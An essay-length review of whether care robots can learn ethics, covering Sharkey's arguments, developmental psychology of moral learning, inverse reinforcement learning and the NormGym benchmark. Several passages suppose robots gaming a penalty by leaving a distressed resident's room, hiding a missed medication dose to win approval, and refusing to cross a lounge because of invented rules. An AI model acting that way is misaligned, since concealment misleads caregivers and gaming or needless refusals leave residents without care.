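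That reply is less convincing for nurses. A trainee who never has to deal with a patient refusing a tablet won't learn how from a novel. If robots learn ethics from nurses, deskilling would also make nurses worse teachers. The first robots on a ward would learn from experienced staff, but robots that arrived twenty years later might have to learn from staff who had always left refusals to a machine.

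### Keeping robots out of moral situations

Sharkey considers two responses to these problems. One is to keep trying to build ethical robots, which could improve people's understanding of ethics. The other, which Sharkey thinks is more responsible, is to identify the situations and social roles that demand moral competence and keep robots out of them. This would rule out autonomous weapons, and it raises serious doubts about robots as nannies, teachers and carers. A robot nanny has to decide when to stop a child from doing something, and even a robot bartender may have to decide whom to stop serving. Sharkey does not object to robots in general and thinks they can benefit people in many ways.

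Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a narrower measure, a moratorium on selling robots that companies claim have ethical reasoning skills. Academic research could continue. Companies could easily evade the moratorium by selling the same robots without the claim, but it would at least deal with the misleading language.

Part of Sharkey's case is weaker now than it was in 2017. The working systems then could do little more than block the way to a hole or decide whether to repeat a reminder, and Sharkey regarded the gap between them and human moral abilities as insurmountable. The planners in current robots can follow a conversation and recognise many dangers that nobody programmed them to look for, so it is harder to claim that robots cannot deal with social situations at all. But these abilities don't show that robots deal with such situations well enough to be left in charge, and Google DeepMind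 itself warns against using its models in healthcare.

Robots are also already entering the settings that worry Sharkey. Poulsen argues that a worldwide shortage of caregivers will make morally capable robots necessary in healthcare, though only with "limited moral freedom", meaning they could make ethical decisions only in situations that designers had chosen beforehand. But the shortage doesn't necessarily justify giving robots these decisions, because they can help with other work. A robot that carries laundry, for example, gives nurses more time for residents who refuse their medication.

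Some tasks are hard to divide like this. Fabio Fossa argues in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues that if a task requires some moral agency when people do it, handing the whole task to an autonomous machine hands over the moral part too. A robot bringing medicine to a resident's bedroom, for example, has to decide whether to knock again, whether to wake her and whether to speak in front of her visitor.

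To see how far a home could follow Sharkey's advice, suppose its robot visits 40 residents three times a day, and they refuse medicine on one visit in 20. That makes 120 visits and six refusals a day. A nurse could easily handle six calls, so the home has no good reason to let the robot decide how to respond to a refusal. But if the robot also called her before each knock, she might as well do the round herself. The home could keep serious decisions with the nurse, but the robot would still have to make small ones and learn from somebody how to make them.

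A robot that refers moral questions to people would also have to recognise which decisions are serious, and this takes some of the competence that Sharkey says robots lack. If a resident says "Just leave it there, dear," she may mean to take the tablet later or to drop it in the bin. The daughter's suggestion about the yoghurt may sound like helpful advice. Designers could make the robot call a nurse whenever anything unusual happens, but many of those calls would be needless.

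In a private home there may be no nurse to call. If a woman living alone falls at three in the morning and tells her robot not to phone anyone, the robot has to obey or override her. To keep the robot from making that decision, someone would have to settle it beforehand, ideally by asking the woman, while she is well, what she would want the robot to do.

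## How people learn morality and whether a robot could learn the same way

Turing's child machine and Malle's plan for teaching norms are both based on the idea that children learn much of their morality from other people. Psychologists broadly agree with this, but they disagree about what children already have before they are taught and how they infer a general rule from a few scoldings. Both questions matter for robots because a teaching method that works on children may depend on something a robot doesn't have.

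In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Nichols (2026) argues that people must learn at least part of their morality, because it varies so much across cultures. Almost every culture has moral prohibitions, but not the same ones. The Mbuti, for example, think it is wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. First cousins may marry in Saudi Arabia but not in parts of Korea. Nichols thinks people also have to learn the distinction they make between acts they shouldn't commit and acts they must stop others from committing.

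### What babies respond to

Babies react to others' distress from birth. In a 1971 experiment, Simner played newborns recordings of another newborn crying, a five-month-old crying, a computer-generated cry and white noise of the same loudness. The newborns cried notably more at the sound of another newborn, and independent groups later replicated the result. Some other mammals show a similar aversion. In a 1964 study, monkeys learned to pull a chain for food. When pulling it also gave another monkey an electric shock, most went hungry rather than keep pulling.

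A baby who cries when another baby cries may only be upset and want comfort for itself. But Nichols also cites a 1981 study by Hay, Nash and Pederson in which six-month-olds tended to focus on another baby who was crying, and often leaned towards it, gestured or touched it.

Anyone building something similar into a robot would have to distinguish between these two reactions. If a care robot loses points whenever it hears a resident cry out, it can avoid the penalty by leaving the room. The penalty would have to depend on how the resident is doing, which the robot can only estimate, rather than on the sounds it detects.

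### Do babies prefer helpers?

Judging a person who causes distress is different from reacting to the distress, and in 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies make such judgements before their first birthday. The babies watched a wooden figure with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Many readers took this as a sign that moral evaluation begins before anyone could have taught it.

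A much larger study did not find this preference. For *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with video displays and analysed the choices of 567 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. Other babies watched one character push a lifeless object up the hill and another push it down, and 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

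Babies might respond differently to live puppets, which the original experiment used, and the preference might be weak or develop later. Still, the hill experiment is now weak evidence of an inborn moral sense. Even a strong preference at six months could have been learned since birth. The newborns' crying is better evidence of an inborn response, but it suggests sensitivity to distress rather than moral judgement.

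### An innate moral grammar

The case for innate moral knowledge now depends more on what older children know. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language from nothing, so part of it must be innate. John Mikhail's *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* defends a parallel argument about morality. Mikhail argues that even young children's moral competence has many features of a legal code, including abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. He thinks critics of innateness miss this because they imagine that children have to learn a list of simple commands such as "share your toys". A review of his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the definition of a moral grammar as a "complex and largely unconscious system" of rules, concepts and principles.

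Mikhail's opponents accept some of this. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, report that parents seldom explain moral rules to young children, and that their instruction is mostly "no!" or "don't!". Yet three-year-olds already have a subtle understanding of rules, sometimes after encountering a rule only once. Partington and colleagues think statistical inference can explain much of what children know beyond what they are taught.

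According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, constructivists hold that children develop their moral views rather than being born with them or copying them from their parents.

### Rewards and being told

Association is the simplest way to learn from experience. A learner can keep one number for each kind of act and adjust it after every outcome:

V ← V + α (r − V)

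Here V is the value of the act so far, *r* is how good or bad the latest outcome was, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for hitting, each scolding counts as −1, and α is 0.5. The value falls to −0.5 after one scolding and −0.75 after two. Psychologists call this model-free learning, because the child doesn't need a model of why hitting leads to trouble.

A value of −0.75 for hitting makes a child less likely to hit, but she can't learn from it whether she must also stop her brother from hitting, or whether the rule applies in somebody else's house. According to *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023), Nichols thinks that reinforcement alone cannot account for the character of people's moral judgements. People know that incest is wrong without having tried it, because somebody told them. Nichols remarks that only "a sadistic parent" would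 train a child by reinforcement when she could state the rule. Many robots learn from rewards, which on this view explain rather little of how children learn morality.

May thinks Nichols goes too far. Parents tell children not to lie, but rarely list the exceptions. A child may learn that white lies are an exception by noticing that nobody punishes them and that she isn't much hurt when somebody tells her one.

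Outcomes also continue to influence how adults make moral decisions. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,328 people faced 13 realistic dilemmas. In each, following a moral rule led to a different choice from weighing costs against benefits. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before the next dilemma, and they moved towards whichever way of deciding had produced better results. A robot could learn this way too, but it would need to see enough outcomes. On a ward where breaking a rule usually does no harm, a robot might see rule-breaking turn out well for months before the first serious accident.

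### From a few examples to a rule

When a parent says "Don't!", the child has to work out what the rule covers. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues studied this with made-up rules in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes their design. Participants saw examples of people breaking a rule, each by causing some outcome, and then judged new cases. They applied the rule to other people who caused such an outcome, but not to people who failed to prevent one. To teach them a rule that covered both, the researchers had to include failures to prevent the outcome among the examples.

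Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle, which also helps explain how children learn words. When two hypotheses both fit the evidence, the evidence favours the one that covers fewer possibilities. May illustrates the principle with a friend who has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times. Every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but a given number comes up one time in six on the smallest die and only one time in ten on the largest. Over 12 rolls, the evidence favours the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 459 to 1.

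If a rule *h* counts |h| different events as violations, and each of *n* examples is a random draw from those events, then

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1 / |h|)ⁿ

where P(h) is how likely the learner thought the rule was before seeing any examples.

Suppose a robot has to work out a hospital ward's rule about medicine trolleys. The rule could be narrow, "Do not leave a trolley unlocked", or broad, "Make sure no trolley stays unlocked". People also break the broad rule when they walk past a trolley that a colleague forgot to lock. If people leave trolleys unlocked 10 times in a typical week and walk past unlocked ones 30 times, they break the narrow rule 10 times and the broad rule 40 times.

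The robot hears the sister in charge scold somebody for leaving a trolley unlocked. That example has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/40 under the broad one, so it favours the narrow rule by 4 to 1. After three such scoldings, the odds are 64 to 1 (4³). If the robot began with no preference, it is now 98% sure of the narrow rule, although nobody has said that walking past an unlocked trolley is acceptable. A single scolding for walking past one would establish the broad rule, because the narrow rule gives that event a probability of zero.

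People need even less evidence than this. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred the narrow rule from one example of somebody deliberately causing the outcome. They suggest that this bias is learned rather than innate, because most of the rules people meet are about what they themselves do. If nine in ten of the rules a learner already knows are of this kind, she starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule, and one scolding about a trolley raises them to 36 to 1. In support of their view, the bias shifted when participants trained on different examples.

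A robot's training could therefore give it a different bias. A robot trained mostly on safety manuals, which often tell staff to ensure that something never happens, might take "Don't leave the trolley unlocked" to mean that it should inspect everybody's trolleys.

Here the manuals would have given the robot the better rule. A good nurse who sees an unlocked trolley locks it, whoever left it unlocked. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays. The size principle can explain why learners arrive at a narrow rule, but that doesn't make the rule correct. A teacher who wants a robot to respond to other people's mistakes has to include failures to act among her examples, which are easy to overlook because nothing visible happens.

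### Whom a rule covers

Learners also have to work out whom a rule applies to, since many rules apply only to some people. For example, only cashiers may take money out of the till. Some psychologists think children have an automatic tribal bias that ties rules to groups. Partington and colleagues tested whether the size principle could explain how children make this link without such a bias.

Researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each said to be breaking the rule by wearing one. They decided whether the other group's ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule too. The researchers varied only the relative size of the groups.

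If Glerks make up 20% of the island, 7 of the 35 ribbon-wearers are Glerks. If each example is drawn at random, four Glerks in a row are (35/7)⁴, or 625, times as likely under a rule for Glerks alone as under a broader one. Four examples from a group that makes up 80% of the island would be much weaker evidence for a rule limited to that group.

| Size of the group shown breaking the rule | Odds that the rule covers only that group, by the size principle | Judgements that extended the rule to the other group |
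|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

People responded to group size in the direction the size principle predicts, which a simple tribal bias can't explain. But they extended the rule far more often than the odds would justify. Partington and colleagues interpret this as a possible bias towards inclusive rules. No single starting bias fits the figures, though, because it would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 in the top row and only about 2 to 1 in the bottom row. People seem to give the statistics less weight than the formula does, perhaps because they doubt that the four examples were chosen at random.

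In a second study of 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds used the group sizes to decide how widely the rule applied. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply it to everybody.

The bias would be useful in a robot. Suppose a nurse corrects a robot four times for entering without knocking, and all four rooms are on a corridor with a fifth of the home's bedrooms. A robot that applied the size principle strictly would conclude, at odds of 625 to 1, that people must knock only on that corridor. A six-year-old would probably knock everywhere, which is what the nurse meant. The examples all came from one corridor because she was working there, so they weren't a random sample.

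Learners can also use how widely people agree on a rule to judge whether it applies everywhere. May describes Nichols's explanation of why people treat stealing as wrong everywhere but accept that wearing pyjamas to school is a matter of local rules. A child in Australia may think that July is a winter month for everyone until she sees films in which it is summer. Similarly, disagreement about cousin marriage suggests that the rule depends on the community, while near-universal agreement about theft suggests that the rule against it does not. A planner trained on text from many countries has more of this evidence than any child.

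### Learning a rule and seeing the point of it

*Learning social rules* accepts that inferring narrow rules makes sense if the rules are arbitrary, but objects that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary. People can ask what a rule is for, extend it to other cases where it would serve the same purpose, and change it where it fails to, as a law with a loophole does. A learner who accepted whatever her teachers said could never improve on it.

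When a robot's lessons don't cover a situation, it needs to consider what its rules are for. People generally assume that anything without a rule against it is permitted, and May reports that Nichols thinks children could learn this assumption from the way adults choose their examples. A robot with a rule against forcing tablets on residents, but none against hiding them in yoghurt, would conclude that hiding them is permitted. Asking what the rule against force is for would help, because if it protects a resident's right to decide what goes into her body, hiding the tablet defeats that purpose too.

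May adds that adults sometimes change their moral views without anybody teaching them a new rule. Americans of many ages and religions became more accepting of gay people within a few decades. May thinks an important reason was that people loved a daughter or a friend who came out as gay, could not reconcile this with condemning other gay people, and so gave up the condemnation. Statistical inference from other people's verdicts doesn't describe this change very well, because many of those verdicts were still negative.

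### Lind's alternative to learning norms one by one

The psychologist Georg Lind would say that even learning norms well is not the main part of becoming morally competent. *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots* (Schmiljun, 2019) applies Lind's theory, which was about people, to robots. It defines moral competence as the ability to resolve problems and conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thinking and discussion and without violence or deceit. By that definition, forcing the tablet on a resident and hiding it in her yoghurt are both failures of competence.

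Lind distinguishes a person's moral orientation, the kind of principle she prefers, from her competence, the ability to apply an orientation consistently while attending to what is different about each situation. Following the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, Lind lists six types of orientation in three groups. The first group concerns a person's own interests, such as avoiding injury, the second concerns the rules of her society, and the third consists of universal principles of justice and reason.

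Two nurses may believe equally strongly in respecting a resident's choices. When the resident refuses her tablet, one nurse puts it away. The other asks why, learns that the tablets have become hard to swallow, and arranges a liquid version. The nurses have the same norms, so teaching the less competent one another norm might not help. Lind would have her discuss difficult cases with people who disagree with her.

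Schmiljun uses Lind's account to criticise Malle, who treats his five elements of moral competence as separable, so that designers can give a robot some and leave out others. Lind sees orientation and competence as two aspects of the same behaviour. On this view, an engineer could not install norms first and add competence later, because competence exists only in how somebody uses her principles. Schmiljun still finds many parallels between the two accounts and thinks they can be merged.

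Lind's theory better describes what human-level judgement requires than Malle's norm base does, but it gives engineers less to work with. Schmiljun leaves open how to turn the six orientations into algorithms and whether a robot needs all of them.

### What children have and robots lack

The comparison between child and robot depends on which of a child's advantages the learning actually needs.

| What children have | Does a robot have it? | Could engineers supply it? | Does learning norms require it? |
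|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes, if its planner is a language model | They already do | Yes, for most norms |
| Statistical inference | Yes | Easily | Yes |
| Assumptions about how far rules extend | Some, from its training | Yes, as starting probabilities | Yes, or it needs many more examples |
| Sensitivity to distress | It can detect some signs | A substitute, such as a penalty for harm | Not for known rules, but perhaps for noticing harm that no rule covers |
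| Concern for approval | No | As a reward | Not if it treats disapproval as information |
| A body that can suffer | No | Only sensors for damage | Probably not, if people tell it what hurts |

Concern for approval seems essential in children, and it serves two purposes. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes artificial agents that learned norms in simulation without any punishment or approval, and notes that sanctions provide both evidence that a norm exists and motivation to comply with it. Children need that motivation, but engineers can program a robot to follow whatever norms it believes its community holds, so a frown only has to give the robot evidence of what those norms are.

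Rewarding a robot for winning people's approval might make it behave worse. Children who badly want approval learn to hide things they have broken, and a robot could learn to conceal a missed dose of medicine for the same reason.

A robot does not need every social habit that children develop. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), children react negatively to norm-breakers by the age of two or three, and by six they may give something up to punish selfishness. These reactions help communities maintain their norms, but few residents would want a robot that told off their visitors.

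A robot's lack of a vulnerable body is harder to make up for. Churchland traces human morality to attachment and pain, and a child who has fallen over knows that falling hurts without being told. A robot can learn from nurses and books that elderly people's skin tears easily. It will be worse at guessing discomforts that people rarely mention, such as embarrassment at being lifted in front of a grandson. Somebody would have to tell it about each of these, or it would have to learn to ask.

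### Can be learned, or must be learned this way?

The way people learn morality is good evidence that a robot can learn norms from them. Three-year-olds learn norms from very few examples, and they may do so through statistical inference that is simple enough to run on any computer.

None of the theories gives much support to the claim that a robot *must* learn morality through an upbringing, as children do. If Nichols is right, children apply general methods of inference to labelled examples, and a program could apply the same methods to a written list of violations without growing up among people. If Mikhail is right, children succeed because they start with a moral grammar. A robot without one could fail to learn even with an excellent upbringing, so designers would have to write the grammar themselves or extract it from the human record. Constructivism supports the claim most, because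 it holds that children actively form their own views. But it describes how children develop and doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the same views.

Testimony also makes teaching and programming less different than they seem. A parent who tells her child "Stealing is wrong" is stating a rule, and a developer who types the same sentence into a robot's constitution is doing something similar. The child then spends years learning what counts as stealing, and people around her can object when she gets it wrong. A robot given only the sentence would miss that part of the education, but it could get some of it from corrections or from what people have written.

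May suggests that AI could help test Nichols's theory. If artificial learners failed to pick up moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this might count against the theory. Current language models can't provide the test because they train on far more language than any child hears. Researchers would need a system that learned from only as many examples as a child gets, most of them no more informative than "Don't!"

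## What norms can be recovered from conduct, correction and disapproval

When a nurse says "Don't!" to a robot, the robot can learn from her only if it already assumes that she objects to something it did, not to noise in the corridor. Every method of learning from people relies on assumptions like this. The robot can't learn all of these assumptions by watching people, because a person's behavior is consistent with almost any set of values.

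### Separating what people value from how they err

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a person with two components. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner *p* turns R into behaviour, and it includes her skill, her habits and her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy,

π = p(R)

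and has to work back to both components. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose a nurse puts away every tablet that a resident refuses.

| What the nurse might want | How she might act on it | What a robot would do if it adopted her aims and planned well |
|---|---|---|
| To respect refusals | Sensibly | Put the tablet away |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit, whatever she wants | Anything at all |
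| To force tablets on people | By always choosing what serves her aims worst | Force the tablet |

All three explanations predict everything the nurse will ever do, so the robot can't choose between them by watching her longer. In the coffee example, a question about an empty table resolved the ambiguity, but only because the robot had already assumed how people choose.

Scientists often deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the aims and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The habit explanation is close to the simplest possible, because it only has to describe what she does. A realistic account of someone's values and failings would be much longer. It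 would have to cover, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (This last step is an informal argument, while the others are proofs.)

People understand one another fairly well and often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, and that these do not come from observation. Some of these assumptions vary between cultures. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

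The result therefore shows that somebody has to give the robot an assumption before it can learn values from people, for example that nurses mostly do what they think is right. It doesn't show that such learning is impossible. Asking the nurse what she values doesn't avoid the need for an assumption, because answering is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth. But that assumption is modest, and people routinely make it about each other.

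### How much does a designer have to assume?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer what people want while assuming little about them. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that she plans nearly optimally or that the robot already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how simulated people, including overconfident and short-sighted ones, planned and used this to infer what they wanted.

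Shah and colleagues found that learning someone's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but their network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed the benefit. They concluded that robots will need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human error.

A robot that makes a wrong assumption about why someone acted can misread what that person wants. In one example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline, probably because she underestimated the work, as people often do. A robot that instead attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that she can do it again.

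Even perfectly rational behaviour leaves some of the reward function undetermined. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected value of Φ in the next state. In effect, the new reward pays the robot for arriving in a state and charges it the same amount for leaving, so the best policy doesn't change.

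*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a count to explain why a policy does not determine the rewards behind it. With ten situations and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but a policy contains only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The other ten rewards have to be set using something other than the policy. Economists commonly fix the value of one action in every situation, for example by setting "do nothing" to zero. This makes no difference to the robot's policy on the ward where it learned. But it assumes that leaving a resident on the floor is neither good nor bad in itself, and the robot may carry that value to a ward where its actions have different results.

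In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss both this ambiguity and human error. They consider it unrealistic to eliminate either, "except possibly in very narrow domains". They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of how people behave led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. A medicine round is a fairly narrow domain, so a designer might usefully study the mistakes that tired nurses make on it.

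Trainees are harder to learn from. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what to do and whose average performance approaches that of the best policy. Without stronger assumptions, a robot can work out which action she prefers in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. For example, it might learn that she most prefers to put a refused tablet away, but not that she considers forcing someone to take it worse than mixing it into yoghurt.

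Mistakes can also reveal what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, a resident who overrates her balance may set off for the garden and show that she prefers it to the library, while a more careful resident stays in her chair.

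### What answers and comparisons leave out

A robot can ask for the evidence it lacks. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm requested demonstrations in three ways. It asked without explanation, asked after performing the task as it currently understood it, or said in plain language which feature it was uncertain about. The researchers expected the last to produce the most useful demonstrations. A robot learning a norm might say "I don't know whether it matters that her visitor is here", and the nurse could then show it a visit with a visitor present and one without.

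Comparisons have a weakness that more answers can't repair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes choices that are hard because the options are about equally good from choices that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. Both produce answers close to 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats both as near-ties. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a person prefers one option are

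ℓ = η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better she would judge it after careful thought, β is how much attention she pays, and η is her habit of favouring, say, the first option shown. The answers reveal only ℓ, so many combinations of values, attention and habit explain them equally well.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People compare each pair 100 times. They choose A over B 60 times, A over C 60 times and B over C 88 times, because the fault in C stands out next to B. The majority prefers the better option in every pair. But when every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the options by total wins, so the robot would conclude that B is best, with 128 wins to A's 120.

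Hidden differences are common in care. A video of a nurse slipping a tablet into yoghurt looks much like a video of a nurse serving yoghurt. Raters who miss the tablet will call the two about equal, and adding more raters who also miss it won't correct the error, so someone has to point it out.

Malle's approach avoids part of this difficulty because the robot learns norms rather than hidden values. Two nurses can follow the same norm even if one would love to force tablets on people and the other would hate to, so the robot only has to learn what people on the ward do and object to. It still has to recognise an objection, and when the norm doesn't clearly cover a case, it needs some idea of what people were trying to protect.

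### Why prohibitions are hard to learn by watching

Objections are also rare where people behave well, so a well-run ward gives a robot little evidence of its most serious prohibitions. Suppose staff force a resident to take a tablet once in 10,000 visits. A robot that watches 2,000 visits has only an 18% chance of seeing this. If a colleague objects on the spot half the time and privately later the other half, the robot has about a 10% chance of seeing both the violation and the objection.

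The absence of force is also evidence, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but its strength depends on how often people would use force if they were allowed to. If they would use it after one refusal in ten, and the robot has watched 50 refusals without seeing any force, the odds favour a prohibition by about 194 to 1 (1/0.9⁵⁰). The estimate of how often people would use force has to come from outside the ward, perhaps from a language model trained on accounts of many badly run wards.

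### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current AI models learn a norm from other people's conduct and disapproval. The motivating example is a new employee at a care home, who has to learn where to walk, when to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks.

The test takes place on a grid that represents a café. A newcomer has errands to do, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a door, among other characters controlled by simple programs. Everyone is subject to one hidden norm out of a library of 50. The norms come in four families:

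- *Access*, such as a door that nobody may use.
- *Procedure*, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- *Coordination*, such as queueing in a zigzag.
- *Allocation*, such as filling the seats from left to right.

Any character can break the norm, but the offender is then marked for one turn with a red X that everyone can see. If the newcomer breaks it, it also loses 20 points, twice what it earns for completing an errand. Li and colleagues made one of the other characters ignore the norm so that there would always be violations to see.

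The norms are deliberately arbitrary. Some researchers call such norms "silly rules", and real communities enforce many of them, such as rules about headgear or how far to stand from a stranger. Using arbitrary norms here also prevents a language model from succeeding by recalling good manners from its training.

The newcomer has 200 steps in which to act, watch and write down what it believes the norm is. It then goes through new episodes in which the shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. Joint success means completing both errands without ever breaking the norm.

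| Newcomer | Joint success in the same café | Joint success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Reinforcement learner (better of two versions) | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Fifty people attempted two norms each, drawn from 25 of the 50 norms. The human figure uses only the best result for each norm, not the average, because the researchers wanted to check that the tasks were possible. So the table doesn't show that ordinary people would beat Opus 5.

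Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its score, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. This favours telling a robot the rules where they have been written down.

The reinforcement learner did badly even after a million practice steps for each norm. One version completed every errand without penalties for violations and collisions, but only about a tenth of them with the penalties. The penalties seem to have made it less likely to act at all, without teaching it which actions were acceptable.

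### Learning from other people's mistakes

The language models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else receive a red X, and hardly at all after they watched people comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not move near characters from another group. It kept this belief while 173 such moves by others went unpunished, and revised it only when it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they relied either on watching others or equally on others' experience and their own.

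On a real ward, a robot like this would have to break each unwritten norm before learning it. That is tolerable when the norm is about queuing for snacks, but the robot would have to make its mistakes about the use of force in something like the Norm Learning Game.

The models also invented norms. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and many of these put some area off limits. A care robot that did this might refuse to cross a lounge for no apparent reason. In another test, the other characters had a consistent habit unrelated to the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm and still scored 100% on six of eight norms. But in one of the other two, it took people's pauses as evidence about queueing and missed that a door was forbidden.

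Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether others were breaking a norm raised its accuracy at that task from 53.4% to 79.9%, but joint success stayed at zero. Training it both to judge violations and to choose permitted actions raised joint success to 13.7%. The trained model's beliefs still barely changed when others received sanctions. This is weak evidence about larger models, which the researchers did not train.

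Learning norms on a real hospital ward would be easier than in NormGym in one respect, because a robot's planner would already know most of them from human text and would have to learn only the local ones. It would be much harder in other respects. NormGym has one fixed norm at a time, and the red X immediately marks the offender. A nurse may raise an eyebrow a minute late, at either the robot or the visitor behind it, and some of her colleagues would not have disapproved.

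### Teachers who disagree

In 2012 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that wants the public to help design robots' behaviour, ran a small study of what happens when people disagree. According to Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), eight people answered an online survey about a robot that has to deliver mail and can't share a lift with the person in its way. The 12 scenarios varied whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, whether they were waiting for the lift or already inside it, and whether the mail was urgent. For each scenario, respondents ranked four behaviours: give way, stand there and do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain the errand and ask whether the person is in a hurry.

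In the researchers' combined rankings, talking to the person always came first and doing nothing came last when the mail was urgent. When it was not urgent, giving way always came first and refusing came last. A learning program then tried out behaviours, receiving the largest reward for the top-ranked one and the largest penalty for the bottom-ranked one, until a PR2 robot chose the top-ranked behaviour every time.

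The Open Roboethics initiative believes this put stakeholders' moral and social norms into the robot, which is a generous description given that there were only eight respondents. The combined ranking also hides dissent. If two of the eight thought that a robot should never question somebody in a wheelchair, the robot would still question her. AJung Moon, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that the experiment was "a lot dumber than you might imagine", since the robot couldn't recognise the situations by itself. Asking the person whether she is in a hurry only postpones the decision, because the robot needs another norm if she says yes.

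A later poll by the same group, with 325 responses, found that people's verdicts on whether a robot should obey depended on who owned it. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes Emma, who is 68 and can't fetch things for herself. Her doctor has told her to stop drinking, and she orders her care robot to bring her a drink. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least sometimes if Emma owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else did. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. A robot would therefore learn that ownership matters if it were trained on verdicts about cases, but not if it were trained on people's stated principles, which leave the question open.

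Designers could respond by adapting the robot's behavior to each person. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) predicts each person's judgments with the method that websites use to recommend films. In one of its two datasets, 444 people gave 9,238 ratings of how appropriate it would be for a robot to do things like vacuum or carry drinks in a living room. Each person rated only about 21 actions, so the program predicts the missing ratings from those of people with similar tastes. It predicted individual ratings better than models that did not use the rater's identity.

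Adapting to each person's ratings works well for a robot that brings drinks to a party, where one guest is pleased and another finds it in the way. It works badly for norms that protect someone other than the rater. If a resident sees nothing wrong with a robot entering bedrooms unannounced, it can enter hers that way, but her rating shouldn't decide whether it does the same to her neighbour.

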